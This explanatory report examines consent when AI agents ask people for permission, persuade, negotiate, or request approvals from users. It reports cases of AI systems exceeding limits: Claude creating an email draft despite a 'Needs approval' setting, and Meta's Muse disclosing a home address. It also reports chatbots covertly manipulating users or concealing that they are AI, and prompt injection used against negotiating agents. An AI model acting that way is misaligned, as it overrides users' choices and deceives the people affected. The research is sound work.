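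Wording seems to matter less than extra steps, though it can make a difference. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy regulation, many changes to the text of cookie banners had no significant effect. An exception was whether the button labels described the choice as a gain or a loss.

### When the request comes in conversation

An AI agent on the phone can steer an answer with words, much as a website can by hiding or colouring buttons. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) defines dark patterns in chatbots as manipulative or deceptive conversational strategies. An agent selling booking software could respond to a plumber's "no" with another question, which is obstruction. It could say "I'll put you down for monthly updates, all right?", which is preselection. It could also ask again at the end of every call until the plumber gives in.

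Chatbots already use some manipulative tactics without anyone asking them to. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test called DarkBench, which found dark patterns in roughly half of its conversations with 14 AI models. The paper also cites evidence that people who recognise a manipulative design still report being influenced by it, and that the same seems to be true of manipulative text from AI models. A warning label may therefore not help much.

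In the most relevant experiment with real people, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of twelve chatbots (*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*). Nine had secret instructions to draw out personal details, and the other three were ordinary chatbots for comparison. More than 90% of the people who talked to the malicious chatbots disclosed personal details. In a separate test, only 24% disclosed any on a form that offered a more personalised chat in return.

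Blunter chatbots that simply kept asking got more information than the friendliest ones, which offered sympathy and shared stories. But people were much more likely to give the blunter chatbots false answers. Of the 40 cases of false information the researchers confirmed, 33 involved the blunter chatbots and four the friendly ones. People also rated the friendly chatbots as less of a privacy risk than the blunter ones, and trusted them about as much as the ordinary chatbots. The friendly approach therefore looks better for a company that wants accurate data and no complaints.

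Larger models seemed to get more information than smaller ones without seeming riskier. All the models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier and are weak by current standards, so today's agents could well be more effective. But the participants were paid to chat, which probably made them more talkative than a busy plumber would be.

The study measured what people disclosed, and nobody asked them for permission to do anything. Several other claims about agents are still inferences from banners:

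- Making a refusal take longer should reduce refusals in a phone call too, but the size of the effect could differ a lot. Some people find it rude to hang up, while others do it at once.
- An agent that remembers people may get more agreement. Participants in the banner experiment were 7 percentage points more likely to accept cookies on websites they normally visited, but familiarity with a brand is not the same as familiarity with a voice.
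- An agent that adapts to each person should do better than a fixed request. Imagine two ways of asking, each of which wins over a different 30% of people. A banner has to use one of them for everybody and gets 30%. An agent that could tell which one would work, or that just tried the second when the first failed, would get 60%.

A provider could test the first of these fairly easily by randomly varying how its agent asks for permission to call again, then asking people a day later what they thought they had agreed to. Comparing their answers with the provider's records would show how much of the consent was real.

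#### When the agent does not ask at all

Agents also need permission from their own users, but a product can be designed so that it doesn't ask them at all. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most interrupted the user often, and the usual alternative was to let an AI model decide what to approve.

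In one test, testers set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. Users may often want this, since someone who asks for an email presumably doesn't mind a draft. But the user in this case had chosen a setting that appeared to require the chatbot to ask first, and could not turn off the automatic approval without blocking the tool or accepting everything.

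Michael and Roesner also cite a *Guardian* report that Muse, Meta's agent, gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house. The agent never asked him, so a better-designed request would not have helped.

### Do bans on dark patterns cover conversations?

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely. It mentions giving some choices more prominence, repeatedly asking users for a choice they have already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. Evidence from banners suggests that prominence matters least of the three.

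The article's ban excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers, so those laws deal with most cookie banners. It also applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which spread their users' content to the public. The Act's definition of an interface includes any software, so the ban could cover a platform's own chatbot. It does not cover a company whose agent telephones a plumber, because the company is not acting as a platform and the plumber is not its user.

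Older and more general laws apply more easily to conversations. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices bans misleading and aggressive selling in any medium, including persistent unwanted sales approaches by phone or email. It protects only consumers, so it would not help a plumber who gets the calls at work. The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these are likely to cause significant harm, and tricking someone into agreeing to another sales call rarely would.

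American law relies mainly on the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, which applies whether a company uses a screen or a voice. In 2023 the agency finalised an order requiring Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, to pay $245 million over button layouts that led players to buy things by accident. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Both cases were about screens, but an agent that misled people into a subscription by phone could face much the same complaint.

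California's privacy law does not count an agreement obtained through a dark pattern as consent. The rule is useful because it takes away what the company gained from the trick. But the law defines a dark pattern as a kind of "user interface", and a court would have to decide whether that includes a conversation.

Proving a violation may be harder than defining one. A regulator can look at one cookie banner and know what thousands of visitors saw, whereas an agent may word its request differently in every call. The GDPR's principle that refusing should be as easy as accepting could still provide a simple test. An auditor could sample recordings and count how many times people had to say no before the agent stopped asking. Once should be enough if the agent needs only one yes to go ahead.

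## How many requests can a person judge with care?

An honest, clear request that is easy to refuse may still get a thoughtless answer if it is the fortieth of the day. Consent fatigue is the decline in attention to each request as requests multiply. It has at least three causes: people run out of time, they get used to requests that look alike, and some conclude that their answer makes no difference. A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. For example, a shorter notice saves time, but it won't help someone who expects the company to ignore the answer.

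### Lack of time

In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, asked how long Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. The policies of the 75 most popular sites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes at 250 words a minute. From audience figures, they estimated that the average user visited 1,462 sites a year. The total is

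10 minutes × 1,462 ≈ 244 hours a year

or 40 minutes a day, when people spent an average of about 72 minutes a day online. (The article's conclusion gives 201 hours, but its own tables give 244.) Skimming would not have saved enough. When the researchers asked people to find a company's street address in a policy, it took them about six minutes, which comes to 154 hours a year.

McDonald and Cranor had to extrapolate the number of sites people visit in a year from monthly data, and few people need to read the privacy policy of a site where they look up one recipe. But even if their estimate of the reading time is ten times too high, reading the policies would take three working days a year.

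The same limit applies to agents' requests, even very short ones. Someone who has T seconds a day for n requests can give each T/n seconds on average. A plumber who spends ten minutes a day on requests can give ten requests a minute each, or a hundred requests six seconds each.

### Habituation

People also stop paying attention to repeated requests, even ones that take only a moment. Psychologists call this habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated. It can start almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning.

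Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested whether people make worse decisions as a result, which a brain scan can't show. Their paper, *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, reports a three-week experiment on people's own phones. Each weekday, 102 students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission for one of four things, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and the students had passed a quiz on these four.

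At first, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance still rejected 76%. The rejection rate also recovered somewhat after a day or more without warnings.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day and knew which permissions were risky, so neither overload nor ignorance explains the drop very well. The drop may be partly because students learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning. But this was equally true for both groups, and the students whose warnings kept changing did much better.

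People also seem to pay less attention to a request when they have already received many from other senders. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings. A company that asks for consent only once a year may therefore still get a careless answer if others have sent the person many requests that week.

### Resignation

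Some people notice a request and have time to consider it, but see no point in refusing. Draper and Turow's *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* describes people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. It treats this resignation as a rational response and argues that companies' routine practices encourage it.

For *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,014 American adults, funded by an unrestricted grant from Facebook. They found that 91% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 79% had come to believe that they had little control. The researchers classed the 74% who agreed with both statements as resigned. In 2015, 58% were resigned, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal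 Data*. Resignation was more common among people with more education, so teaching people about data collection may not reduce it.

This definition of resignation is broad, since someone can believe they have little control and still use what they have. A smaller share of respondents, 46%, agreed that trying to protect their data makes no difference, which is closer to giving up. The causes of fatigue also overlap, as 73% said they didn't have time to keep up with ways to control their information.

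Resigned people seem more likely to say yes. In the survey, 74% of people were resigned, and 47% would have given a supermarket personal information in exchange for discounts. Of those who would have accepted the offer, 81% were resigned. These figures imply that about 51% of resigned people would have accepted, compared with 34% of the others. The survey can't show whether resignation caused the difference.

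People who have become resigned to the idea that their answers don't matter are also partly right, because many websites track visitors who have clicked "reject all". Better wording will not persuade people otherwise if companies keep ignoring their answers.

### Permission prompts in a coding tool

The most direct evidence on AI agents comes from Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which an agent writes and runs software on the user's computer. By default, the agent used to ask for approval before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic handed most of these decisions to an automated check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's post explaining the change, reports that users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented for approval.

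A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful person will approve 99% of them. The company therefore also ran an experiment. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.)

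Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions. Adding the testers' review to the check would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943.

There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers:

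- Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, one that lets its agents work for longer without interruption.
- The testers were not working on their own projects. A programmer whose own files were at risk would probably have looked harder.
- The drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between people, because those who click quickly get through more prompts.
- Fatigue can't explain why five in six testers missed the command even early in a session. Many of them may never have read the prompts at all, or may have assumed that a test environment was safe.

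Anthropic doesn't claim that the check is better than a careful person. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The post warns that the check should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

People can do much better than the testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of emails and travel. One group of 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. The group blocked about 60% of these and spent about eight seconds on each request.

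This task was easier because the requests were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third deserved a refusal, which gave people good reason to keep looking. Some approvals weren't mistakes in any ordinary sense. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would appreciate.

Approval prompts from coding agents are often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 user reports, notes that these prompts typically show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. In 80 of the reports, users had switched to approving everything automatically, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

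Many people try to save their attention for the requests that matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 software practitioners, in which 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% checked more closely when an agent asked to change or delete something or gain wider powers. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

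This is a sensible way to use limited attention, as long as people can tell which requests are risky. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found that people adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. But some participants had become less attentive without noticing at the time.

### Many small requests or a few large ones

People rejected 3% of single actions but 39% of plans, which suggests that they judge a few large requests better than many small ones. That would make sense, since a plan arrives before the work starts and shows what the individual steps are for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to websites, recommends something similar. It predicts that one user's agents could make thousands of decisions a day, too many to approve separately. Users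 would instead approve a broad aim, such as booking travel for a conference, and software would turn it into narrow permissions.

But the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. A plan has many steps, and a user who dislikes one of them may reject the whole plan. Suppose that users object to 3% of steps, and that their objections are independent of each other. The chance that they reject a plan with 16 steps is then

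1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

even if they pay no more attention to each step than they would to a single prompt. People may also reject a plan simply because they want to revise it. A better test would be to plant the same dangerous command in a plan for some testers and in a single prompt for others, and compare how many notice.

Fewer requests do not always make people more careful. Another group in Yan's study set general rules first and then saw an average of 11 requests instead of 18. They approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. The reason is unclear, but setting rules may have made people feel safer than they were.

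A request can also be too large. A website visitor who ticks one box to agree to calls from 5,329 companies has answered only one request, but could not have given informed consent however much attention they paid. The GDPR requires consent to be specific, which favours many small requests, but people with limited attention can more easily handle a few large ones.

A reasonable compromise is for the agent to ask once about a whole task, with limits that fit in a sentence or two, and to ask again only before exceeding them. The woman with the leak could approve calls to no more than five plumbers and a price of up to $200. Her assistant would have to ask her again before calling a sixth plumber or accepting a quote of $250.

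### What carries over to recipients

All of these studies tested people in the position of a user, so the results apply only partly to the plumber who gets the call.

The woman knows why her assistant is calling the plumber, but he has to work it out from what it tells him, like a programmer who sees a single command without the plan. He is therefore likely to judge each request less well than she would, even when he isn't tired.

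The plumber also can't have his requests combined into fewer, larger ones. The woman's assistant can combine its questions to her because they all concern one leak, but the plumber's requests come from unrelated households. Even if each assistant asks him only one brief, polite question, he will still get a hundred.

Fatigue probably makes users more likely to agree to requests and recipients more likely to refuse them. A tired programmer clicks "yes" because refusing would slow down a task they want finished. A tired neighbour who gains nothing from a call will hang up or stop answering. A plumber is somewhere in between, since any call might be a job.

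The harm from consent fatigue depends on whether the rule is opt-in or opt-out. Under an opt-in rule, a tired plumber who ignores requests avoids unwanted conversations but may lose good customers. Under an opt-out rule, the calls continue because he never gets round to objecting. No experiment has yet tested consent fatigue in people whom agents contact, but one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could send volunteers different numbers of requests a day, including a few that the volunteers had said in advance they would want, and count how many of the wanted requests each volunteer missed.

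### Ten million agents, five strangers each

Suppose that 10 million agents each ask five strangers a week for permission to start a conversation, and that each request takes ten seconds to judge. Neither number is extravagant. Muse alone has attracted more than 10 million accounts, and ten seconds is only a little longer than Yan's participants took. The weekly load is

10,000,000 × 5 = 50 million requests

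50,000,000 × 10 seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 139,000 hours

Just deciding whether to have the conversations would take the equivalent of nearly 3,500 people working full time. But if the requests were spread evenly over about 270 million American adults, each person would get one about every five weeks, and hardly anyone would mind.

Requests won't be spread evenly, because agents have reasons to contact some people far more than others. The table shows what happens if half of the requests go to 500,000 small businesses and a tenth go to 10,000 well-known people, such as journalists, professors and company founders. These shares are invented for illustration.

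| Who gets the requests | Requests a week in total | Requests a week for each | Time a week for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 well-known people | 5 million | 500 | 83 minutes |
| 500,000 small businesses | 25 million | 50 | 8 minutes |
| Everyone else | 20 million | About one every 13 weeks | Less than a second |

The plumber's eight minutes a week cover fifty requests, or ten per working day. That is about twice the number of warnings that the students in Vance and colleagues' experiment saw while they were learning to ignore them. The estimate of ten seconds per request also leaves out the time lost to the interruption. If a plumber has to put down a wrench and dry his hands, a request may take him a minute, which makes 50 minutes a week. At a minute each, the well-known people would spend more than eight hours a week on requests, or a full working day.

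The load can also be very uneven within a trade. Suppose that in the town where a hundred households each call three of the twenty plumbers, all the assistants consult the same directory and pick the same top three. Each household still makes only three calls, but those three plumbers now get a hundred calls each instead of fifteen, too many to judge with care. The other seventeen, who could judge some of those requests with care, get none.

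As with political calls, a limit on each sender would not solve this, because five strangers a week is already a modest number. If the 10,000 well-known people were to receive only ten requests a week each, the 10 million agents together could send them only 100,000 a week, so each agent could write to one of them about once every two years. A single agent cannot tell when its turn has come, so the limit would have to apply to the total each recipient receives.

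## Can people consent to being persuaded or bargained with by a machine?

Even a plumber who gets only a few requests a week and thinks carefully about each one can misjudge what he is agreeing to. Suppose an AI assistant asks whether he has a minute to talk about a leak, and he says yes. Ten minutes later he has taken $40 off his price and promised to come on a Sunday. He agreed to the conversation, but it is less clear that he agreed to everything the assistant did to change his mind.

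The argument that he did not consent starts from the requirement that consent be informed. Someone who consents to persuasion therefore needs to know something about the method. Some methods work only while they stay hidden. An invented deadline, for example, won't hurry anyone who knows it is invented. People can't have given informed consent to a method that works on them only because they don't know about it. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum similarly define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions.

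But people knowingly accept a lot of influence whose details they can't see. Television viewers know that advertisers use psychology on them. Someone who hires a coach is paying to be changed, and rarely asks for the theory behind the exercises. Audiences at magic shows pay to be fooled and don't want to learn how it was done. People can therefore consent to a hidden method if they know roughly what will happen and where it will stop, as when a magician hides a volunteer's watch but has to return it.

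That reply is largely right, but its examples rely on a shared understanding of the limits, which took a long time to develop. A plumber knows that human customers haggle by pretending they can't pay more, mentioning a cheaper quote and sounding disappointed. Similarly, American lawyers' ethics rules generally don't treat a negotiator's claim about the lowest acceptable price as a statement of fact. No such understanding exists yet for a machine that drafts many replies and uses another model to pick the best, as the Zurich researchers' system did on Reddit.

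### How persuasive AI models are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points.

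Choosing the best of at least twelve drafts added 2.3 points for freely downloadable models, but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

This last result may seem to conflict with an earlier experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, gender, politics and a few similar details, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. But the confidence interval ran from 26% to 161%, and the much larger study is the better guide. Personal data may still help an agent in other ways, for example by letting it identify which plumber is short of work.

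AI models are now more persuasive than people who persuade for a living, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people arguing for the same positions on British policy. The table shows how far each moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

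| Who did the persuading | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

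A phone call imposes much the same limit. At 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes about two minutes, and most plumbers would interrupt well before the end. A human caller can also talk as fast as a machine. AI callers may therefore have a smaller advantage over people than AI chatbots do. Plumbers still have some reason for concern, because the AI tied with some of the world's best debaters.

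People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely predicted whether listeners felt it had made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Unnoticed falsehoods are a bigger problem for consent than the strength of the persuasive effect. Someone who agrees to hear a case presumably expects the facts in it to be true, and can't withdraw from a conversation over a falsehood they haven't noticed.

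In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying facts changed opinions most but was the least effective way to get people to sign. Having people plan how they would act, or make small commitments before larger ones, led more of them to sign.

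Salespeople have used both techniques for generations, but the techniques suggest that a warning to check the facts would protect people from only part of what an agent can do. Someone on guard against false claims may not notice that they have said "yes" to three easy questions just before the hard one.

### Effects that fade or hardly appear

Most of the change in opinion wears off. In a follow-up to the contest with debaters five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. The AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

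The fact that persuasion fades is reassuring in politics, where a changed opinion has to last until election day to affect a vote. It is much less so in a sale or negotiation, where the effect has to last only until the person says yes. A plumber might regret a discount the next morning, for example, but would already have given it.

These experiments also paid people to talk about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary version,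 and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers estimate that these effects would have shifted a ballot on the question by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The hidden version had few opportunities to persuade. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. Participants were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it.

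These results weaken the argument that people can't consent to persuasion because it has to be hidden to work. People in the open conversation were far more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still persuaded them. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding, because the passages that mentioned basic income had a median length of 54 words in the hidden version and 212 in the open one. A hidden argument as long as the open one might have done better.

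Hidden persuasion worked much better in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent ebook readers each chose an ebook to keep. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot was told to promote those books, 61.2% did. Fewer than a quarter of that chatbot's users noticed any bias.

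The two results fit together fairly well, because few people ever raise basic income with a chatbot, while everyone who asks one for a book is already discussing what to choose. A sales agent that calls a plumber about booking software can also raise the subject itself.

In the shop, too, concealment made the chatbot less persuasive. When it was instructed to hide its intentions, only 14.6% of people noticed a bias, but the share who picked a sponsored book fell to 40.7%. A company might therefore do better by promoting its products openly, if customers who noticed the bias would not punish it.

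### What an AI has to disclose

Laws on persuasion by AI mostly just require disclosure that the speaker is a machine. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design systems that interact directly with people to inform them, no later than the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that summer gave providers of existing systems until 2 December to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect.

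Article 50 protects anyone who talks to an AI, including a plumber at work. It doesn't require the AI to disclose who sent it, what its goal is or how it will pursue that goal.

American states have narrower rules. California's BOT Act, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It was written for social media accounts and doesn't clearly cover phone calls. Maine requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with a chatbot that might pass for a person. Utah generally requires disclosure in consumer transactions only if the consumer clearly asks, with stricter rules for some licensed professions. The Maine and Utah laws protect consumers, so they probably don't cover a plumber who gets a call from a customer's AI assistant.

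A duty to answer truthfully when asked also depends on people asking and on the AI complying. *RealityTest* (2026), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave people scenarios in which they might be talking to a machine. Only 31% of their responses directly asked whether they were. The direct questions were then put to AI models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time in text, and between 10% and 57% in speech, depending on the model. A single instruction not to reveal it reduced the rate to below 30% for even the best models.

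### Does disclosure repair consent?

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers became curt and judged the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

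*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

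Both results can be true, because disclosure can affect whether people listen without affecting how they respond to what they hear. Suppose that half of the people who get a sales call listen to the pitch and 40% of those buy, which makes 20 sales per 100 calls. If disclosure reduces the share who listen from 50% to 10%, and 40% of those still buy, sales fall by 80%, to 4 per 100. The people in the labelling experiment had agreed to read the message for pay, so a label was unlikely to stop them reading it.

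The technology and the tasks also differed. Bots in 2019 followed scripts, so people had good reason to expect a poor conversation. Luo and colleagues found that the penalty was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and far more people have used it now. Taking out a loan also costs money, while agreeing more strongly with a policy does not. The evidence on labels is mixed, though. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, describes some experiments in which an AI label made messages less persuasive and others in which it made little difference.

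A recent trial suggests that the penalty has shrunk in sales as well. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, tested a sales chatbot called Javo that introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. On 20 websites that also had human staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo went on to buy or book, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Javo cost 1.8% as much per conversation. But Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo. The comparison also covers only people who chose to chat, and those willing to chat with a machine may differ from those who chat with staff. It offers little evidence about how people respond when a phone call interrupts them.

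#### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Disclosing an AI's purpose can do more than disclosing its identity. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short warning that AI models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their views by about half. Also telling them which side the AI would take made no further difference, so a general warning may be enough.

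A similar warning did little in the ebook shop. Some participants learned in advance that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. Of these participants, 55.5% still picked a sponsored book, which was not significantly different from the 61.2% who did so without the warning. Chance would produce 20%, so the warning removed at most a modest part of the chatbot's influence. This may be because people often care about their politics but have less reason to resist a sponsored novel, which could be just as good as any other.

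Disclosure should not be judged only by whether it makes people resist, just as informing patients before surgery is not meant to reduce the number of operations. If the plumber knows that a machine is trying to get his price down and lowers it anyway because the job is nearby, his consent is as good as it would be with a human customer. In the political experiments, the half of the effect that survived the warning could reflect good arguments, and some of the other half may have disappeared because the warning made people too suspicious to accept good arguments.

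Disclosing that an AI may be selective doesn't show listeners which of its claims are false, and few people can check them during a call. The provider is much better placed to stop its agent from making things up.

### When AI callers ask for money

Some of the best evidence from real phone calls comes from debt collection, because lenders make millions of calls and record who pays. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender that used both human and AI callers between 2021 and 2023. Each month, the company randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers from the start.

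By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than human callers. People then took over all the cases and closed most of the gap, but nearly 1 point of it remained a year later. Borrowers who had dealt with the AI were also slightly more likely to miss later payments.

Part of the reason seems to be that a promise to a machine feels less binding. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise an AI they would pay, and those who did were less likely to keep the promise. But borrowers were no quicker to hang up on the AI.

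The AI callers followed simple scripts in an obviously synthetic voice, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current agents. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports a contrasting result from another pair of field experiments. AI debt collectors that did not identify themselves outperformed human workers by 49% to 94% when the emotion they displayed suited the situation.

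This is a good example of a method that consent may not cover. A borrower who pays because the caller sounds worried for them is responding to a worry that nobody has. A human collector can fake concern too, but a borrower who knows the caller is a machine at least knows not to pay out of politeness. The company leaves out that the caller is a machine because of how the borrower might react.

### Bargaining with a machine

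Consent to bargaining is easier to infer than consent to persuasion, because both sides know that their interests conflict. A plumber who quotes $150 expects some customers to ask for $130. But agents can change which side is likely to get the better deal without breaking any of the rules of bargaining.

One way is simply to ask more people. Suppose plumbers' quotes for a job are spread evenly between $100 and $200. If an assistant collects n independent quotes, the lowest will on average be

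$100 + $100 / (n + 1)

With three quotes, that is $125, and with twenty it is about $105. The assistant has saved its user another $20 without needing to haggle well or say anything untrue. None of the plumbers can complain about competition as such. But the lowest of twenty quotes is more likely to come from a plumber who has misjudged the job, which economists call the winner's curse. The other nineteen plumbers will also have spent time on quotes for nothing.

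Better agents also get better deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI models buy and sell consumer goods for imaginary users, and found that the results depended heavily on which model each side had. In Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, making 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. A stronger model gained its user roughly $2 to $3 per item, on an average price of about $20. The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse.

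This complicates consent because a person who gets a slightly worse price from a better negotiator has nothing to compare it with, while someone who loses an argument at least knows there was one. The plumber could ask whether the caller is an AI, but learning which model it uses would probably mean little to him.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, reports on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share of what was at stake. Some entrants tried tricks that wouldn't work on a person, such as hiding instructions in a message to take control of the other side's agent. People may also respond to warmth or pressure quite differently from AI agents.

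### Mistakes that cost users money

An agent can also bargain badly for its own user. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including fees and tax. Zhu and colleagues saw agents exceed their users' budgets and accept unreasonable offers. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built in 2025, agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so sellers gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering better quality.

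That last error would hurt plumbers as well as users. If assistants hire whoever answers first, a good plumber who finishes a job before returning calls will lose work to a worse one who lets a machine answer the phone.

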